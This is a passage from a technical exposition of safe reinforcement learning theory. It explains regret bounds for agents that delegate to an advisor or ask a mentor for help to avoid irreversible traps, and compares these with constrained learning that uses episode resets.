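In the two mirror-image worlds, one delegation is enough to tell the agent which world it is in. Suppose the agent draws the first world and wants to choose a. In the second world, the advisor would never choose a, so the agent delegates. The advisor chooses a, which rules out the second world, and the agent acts alone from then on.

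The agent never enters a trap by its own choice while the true hypothesis is still on its list. This is because it directly takes only actions that the real advisor might have taken, and the advisor never destroys long-run value. The probability that the agent discards the true hypothesis by bad luck is at most about ηN.

The agent also rarely delegates. When it delegates its planned action, hypotheses with a combined probability of at least η imply that the advisor never takes this action, while the hypothesis the agent is following implies that the advisor takes it with probability above ε. The advisor's choice therefore gives some information about which hypothesis is true. The agent's initial uncertainty is ln N, so the expected number of delegations is at most of order ln N/(ηε), however long the agent runs. With ten hypotheses, η = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the explicit version of this bound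 is about 6,060 delegations.

### Where the bounded loss per error enters

Kosoy bounds the normalised regret, averaged over the hypotheses, by a constant times the sum of four terms. A is the number of actions, and t_M is the average over the hypotheses of the earlier measure of how fast normalised value changes with γ.

| Term | What causes the loss |
|---|---|
| ηN | The agent may discard the true hypothesis. |
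| t_M/ℓ | Recoverable errors leave the agent in a worse state at the end of an interval. |
| √((1−γ)·ℓ·ln N/η) | The agent follows a wrong hypothesis during an interval. |
| (1−γ)·ℓ·ln N·(1/ε + A)/η² | Delegated steps disrupt the agent's plan. |

The second term comes from the bound on recoverable errors. At the end of an interval, the agent may be in a different state from where the best policy would have led. But neither the agent nor the advisor has destroyed long-run value, so the expected normalised values in the two cases differ by at most 2(1−γ)t_M. About 1/((1−γ)ℓ) intervals fit into the effective horizon. Multiplying the two cancels the factor 1−γ and gives 2t_M/ℓ.

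For the robot's line, where t_M is 5.4, intervals of 100 steps limit this loss to 0.108 and intervals of 1,000 steps to 0.0108. Longer intervals reduce it further but make the agent follow a wrong hypothesis for longer, which increases the third term. Similarly, a low threshold η protects the true hypothesis but keeps implausible ones on the list, which cause more delegations.

Kosoy balances the terms by making η proportional to (1−γ)^(1/4) and ℓ proportional to (1−γ)^(−1/4). The third term is then of order

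√((1−γ) · (1−γ)^(−1/4) · (1−γ)^(−1/4)) = (1−γ)^(1/4),

and the other three are of the same order. The normalised regret therefore tends to 0 as γ approaches 1, even though the world may contain traps. The number of delegations grows only as (1−γ)^(−1/4), so the advisor is needed for a vanishing share of the steps.

The regret bound shrinks slowly as the effective horizon grows, and cutting it to a tenth requires a horizon 10,000 times longer. The constants are also large. For ten hypotheses, three actions, ε = 0.1 and t_M = 5.4, the factor in front of (1−γ)^(1/4) is 118 times an unspecified constant. Even if that constant were 1, the bound would be informative only for horizons beyond about 190 million steps, because normalised regret can never exceed 1. The agent also needs to know γ in advance to choose η and ℓ.

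Return time has a mild effect on the regret bound. Longer return times allow a larger t_M, but the bound grows only with the fourth root of t_M + 1, so return times that are sixteen times longer roughly double the bound.

### Does the result really cover traps, and can an advisor be this good?

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, an earlier version of this work, contains a proof that discards all states the agent cannot reach from its starting state. The proof keeps every state the agent can reach, even if the agent cannot get back from it. In the two-action example, it keeps the trap, which is one step from the start and has no way out. A reader objected that discarding states could leave only one, and that the result seemed to apply only if every state is reachable from every other. That condition would exclude traps, but the proof does not require it.

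The conditions on the advisor are harder to defend. A person may act sensibly alone and still fail when taking over from a machine halfway through a plan. If the agent has begun building a nuclear reactor and the advisor doesn't understand reactors, we have little reason to expect the advisor's next action to be safe. One remedy is a diary in which the advisor writes down the reasons for each action. The theory treats this diary as part of the environment. The agent takes only actions that the advisor might take, so if the advisor wouldn't start on a reactor without writing an explanation, the agent has a reason to write one too. This idea is still informal, and the regret bound doesn't establish that people would keep such a diary well enough.

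*Merely Sane Advisor* calls the requirement "still unrealistic for humans in the real world", because the advisor must already be able to avoid any catastrophe. For example, an advisor who hesitates on the gravel of cell 2 violates the first condition.

### When the advisor cannot avert the catastrophe alone

A 2017 extension of the theory relaxes this requirement. Let C now contain the states in which the agent has averted the catastrophe. Outside C, the catastrophe occurs with probability δ per step, and T is the expected time the optimal policy takes to reach C. The advisor must still preserve long-run value inside C. Outside C, it only has to meet the two conditions in an imaginary world without the catastrophe, and it may violate them with probability δ per step. The advisor may now hesitate outside C, because hesitating does no lasting harm in that imaginary world.

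The regret bound follows in three steps, for a hazard with δ at least 1−γ:

1. In the world without the hazard, the earlier theorem applies with t_M of order T. The agent's normalised regret ρ is then of order ((1−γ)T)^(1/4).
2. The proof also scores the agent by a reward of 1 per step in C and at most 1/2 per step elsewhere. The best policy's normalised score is at least γ^T, by Jensen's inequality. An agent within ρ of it can therefore spend at most 2T + 2ρ/(1−γ) steps outside C, discounted in the usual way.
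3. With the hazard restored, the catastrophe strikes during this time with probability at most of order δ(T + ρ/(1−γ)).

If T is much shorter than the effective horizon, the term with ρ dominates, and the normalised regret is of order

δ · T^(1/4) · (1−γ)^(−3/4).

This is small if the mean time to a catastrophe, 1/δ, is much longer than T^(1/4) times the effective horizon to the power 3/4. The mean time can still be much shorter than the effective horizon, so an agent that does nothing would almost certainly meet the catastrophe.

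In one example, the agent must enter a secret code of n binary digits to avert a catastrophe. It can type 0, type 1 or delete the last digit. Once it has typed n digits, pressing 0 or 1 again confirms the code. Confirming the right code ends the danger, while confirming a wrong one causes the catastrophe. The agent earns a reward of 1 per step unless the catastrophe happens. When the right code is on the screen, the advisor recognises it and confirms it with probability ε. When a complete but wrong code is on the screen, the advisor deletes a digit, except that with probability δ it confirms the code by mistake. Otherwise, it types and deletes at random.

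Let δ = n^(−5) and 1−γ = n^(−6). A policy that knows the code needs about n steps and fails with probability of order n^(−4). The advisor alone needs on the order of 2^n steps to find the code by chance and almost certainly fails. For n = 30, that is about a billion steps, while the catastrophe strikes after 24 million steps on average. For the learning agent, the theorem gives a failure probability of order

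n^(−5) · n^(1/4) · n^(18/4) = n^(−1/4),

which tends to 0 as n grows.

The agent can succeed because it starts with a fixed number N of candidate codes instead of searching all 2^n. It needs the advisor's help only to identify the right one. The agent may type a candidate itself, since the advisor might press any key while the code is incomplete. It then delegates the confirmation to the advisor. If the advisor keeps deleting the last digit, the candidate is probably wrong.

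The rate n^(−1/4) is very pessimistic for this task. With ten candidates, n = 30 and ε = 0.1, an agent could type each candidate and delegate the confirmation 44 times before moving on, and it would miss the right code about 1% of the time. The whole procedure takes fewer than 1,500 steps, and the probability that the hazard occurs during them is about 0.006%. The theorem's rate, before any constant factor, is 0.43 at n = 30 and doesn't fall to 0.1 until n = 10,000.

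### Asking for help in unfamiliar states

A finite list of hypotheses is a strong assumption for an agent that never sees exactly the same situation twice. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) replace it with an assumption about similar situations, which they call local generalisation. Each situation is a point in k-dimensional space, and the agent can ask a mentor, who shows the action that the mentor's own fixed policy would take there. If the agent instead uses the mentor's action from another situation, the probability of a catastrophe is assumed to change by at most L times the distance between the two situations. Regret is the mentor's probability of avoiding catastrophe throughout minus the agent's, so low regret means only that the agent is nearly as safe as the mentor, or safer.

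Similarity alone isn't enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the agent asks the mentor in only a vanishing share of steps, its worst-case regret tends to 1. They divide a line of length 1 into many sections and choose separately for each section which of two actions is right. The wrong action carries no risk at a section's ends and the most risk in the middle. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, L = 1 and the agent acts a million times but asks only 1,000 times. It must then guess in at least 90% of the sections. A guess carries an average risk of 1 in 80,000, so over a million steps the agent survives with a probability of only about 0.001%, whereas the mentor always survives.

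The agent can avoid this problem if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of policies that is simple enough for an ordinary learner to predict. The class must either have a finite Littlestone dimension, or have a finite VC dimension while the situations aren't too concentrated in any one region. Both dimensions measure how many different patterns of action the class can produce. The agent predicts the mentor's action with a standard learning algorithm trained on the mentor's answers to occasional random questions, which limits the number of wrong predictions. It also asks the mentor whenever the current situation is too far from the nearest one in which it has seen the mentor take the predicted action, which limits the risk from each wrong prediction.

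That paper leaves open whether an agent can also earn a high reward in an MDP with irreversible actions. The later paper by Plaut and colleagues answers yes, with slightly different settings for the algorithm. The orders of magnitude for one dimension and t = 100 million steps, leaving out L, logarithms and the complexity of the policy class, are:

| Quantity | Rate for k = 1 | Value |
|---|---|---|
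| Random questions | t^(3/4) | 1,000,000 |
| Wrong predictions | t^(1/4) | 100 |
| Largest distance without asking | t^(−1/2) | 0.0001 |
| Total added risk, R | t^(−1/4) | 0.01 |

The total risk R is the number of wrong predictions times the distance. R goes to 0 as t grows, even though the agent keeps making mistakes.

Plaut and colleagues derive a bound on lost reward from their bound on risk. Their algorithm never observes the risks, so the same guarantee holds for every risk function that satisfies local generalisation, even one that has nothing to do with catastrophe. Suppose the "risk" of an action is the total variation distance between the distribution of next states it leads to and the distribution that the mentor's action would lead to. The expected sum of these distances is then at most R. Each distance lowers the agent's expected later reward by at most that distance times t,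 because no more than t reward remains. These losses therefore add up to at most t·R in expectation. Differences in immediate reward add at most R, if rewards also generalise locally. The agent's expected total reward is therefore at most (t+1)·R below the mentor's, which in the example is about a million out of a possible 100 million.

In k dimensions, both the regret and the number of questions are of order t^((2k+1)/(2k+2)), again ignoring logarithmic factors. Halving the average regret per step takes 16 times as many steps if k = 1, but about 4 million times as many if k = 10. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds are barely sublinear in high dimensions, because the agent has to ask questions throughout the space. They suggest that initial examples could help. They also assume that the agent can measure distances perfectly, which amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar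 situations, and no such detector exists.

Kosoy's agent approaches the best possible value even if its advisor rarely takes a good action, as long as the advisor never takes a disastrous one. Plaut and colleagues' agent approaches only the mentor's performance, but the mentor may make irreversible mistakes. The regret bound in Kosoy's theorem depends on the number of hypotheses and actions, and the states affect it only through t_M. Plaut and colleagues instead describe this bound as growing linearly with the number of states.

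### Learning with resets

In October 2026, Zuo and colleagues proved a regret bound for agents that have no advisor and do not know a safe policy. Their agent acts in episodes of H steps and restarts after each one. Every action has a cost, which the agent observes with noise, and the average cost must stay below a limit at every step, so a low-cost step cannot make up for a high-cost one. The agent may exceed the limit while it learns, but the theorem also bounds the total excess.

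Their algorithm keeps every action that might still be safe. It removes an action once the data show that its cost is too high or that it can lead to a state with no safe action left. This is the deletion procedure for the safe set S, with estimates in place of known transitions. Among the remaining actions, the algorithm plans optimistically, adding a larger bonus where outcomes have varied more.

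How long the agent needs to recognise an unsafe action depends on why the action is unsafe. If the action's own cost exceeds the limit by Δ, its difficulty is 1/Δ². If the action is unsafe only because it can lead to a doomed state, its difficulty is the doomed state's difficulty divided by the probability of reaching that state. A state's difficulty is the sum of the difficulties of its unsafe actions.

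Suppose each of the three actions on the ice of cell 1 exceeds the limit by 0.5, and consider a step well before the end of an episode. Each action has a difficulty of 4, so cell 1 has a difficulty of 12. On the gravel of cell 2, walking left always leads to the ice and has a difficulty of 12. Staying and walking right lead there one time in ten and have a difficulty of 120 each. The total for cell 2 is 252, which is also the difficulty of learning that the robot shouldn't step left from cell 3. If staying and walking right led to the ice only one time in a million, the total would be about 24 million. The safe set would be the same, but a learner would need far longer to find it.

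Over K episodes, both the regret and the total violation grow at most in proportion to √K, apart from logarithms and terms that don't depend on K. Halving the average regret therefore takes about four times as many episodes. If the total reward of safe policies has no variance, the regret eventually grows only logarithmically. Zuo and colleagues also construct problems in which no algorithm can avoid a loss that depends on this variance and on how hard it is to identify unsafe actions.

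These rates are much better than those for agents with a single attempt, but each violation during learning may mean that a robot has fallen off the cliff. The agent can continue learning after such an accident because the resets limit the return time from every state, even those in U, to H steps.

### Which guarantees use return times?

The proofs differ in what they assume a single error can cost.

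| Method | Outside help | Cost of an error in the proof | Uses return time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration with a way home | Belief about the dynamics | None stated; limits the probability of no return | No |
| Delegation | Advisor and N hypotheses | About 2(1−γ)t_M in normalised value | Yes, through t_M |
| Delegation under a hazard | The same, with a weaker advisor | The same, plus a risk of δ per step of delay | Yes, twice |
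| Questions in unfamiliar states | Mentor and a distance measure | All the remaining reward | No |
| Step-wise constraints | Resets and observed costs | At most the rest of the episode | No |

In some worlds, return times could sharpen the bound for questions in unfamiliar states. The bound (t+1)·R includes the factor t because an agent that ends up in a different state might lose all the remaining reward. But if the mentor's policy has the same gain from every state, its expected total rewards from two different states differ by at most twice the span of its bias, over any number of steps. The regret is then at most R·(1 + 2·span), and the span is at most the policy's expected travel time from the worst state to the best. With R = 0.01 and a span of 100, the agent would lose at most about 2 in total reward, compared with a limit of a million without this assumption. This doesn't help on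 the robot's line, where a policy has the same gain at the foot of the cliff as in the charging area only if it earns nothing in either.
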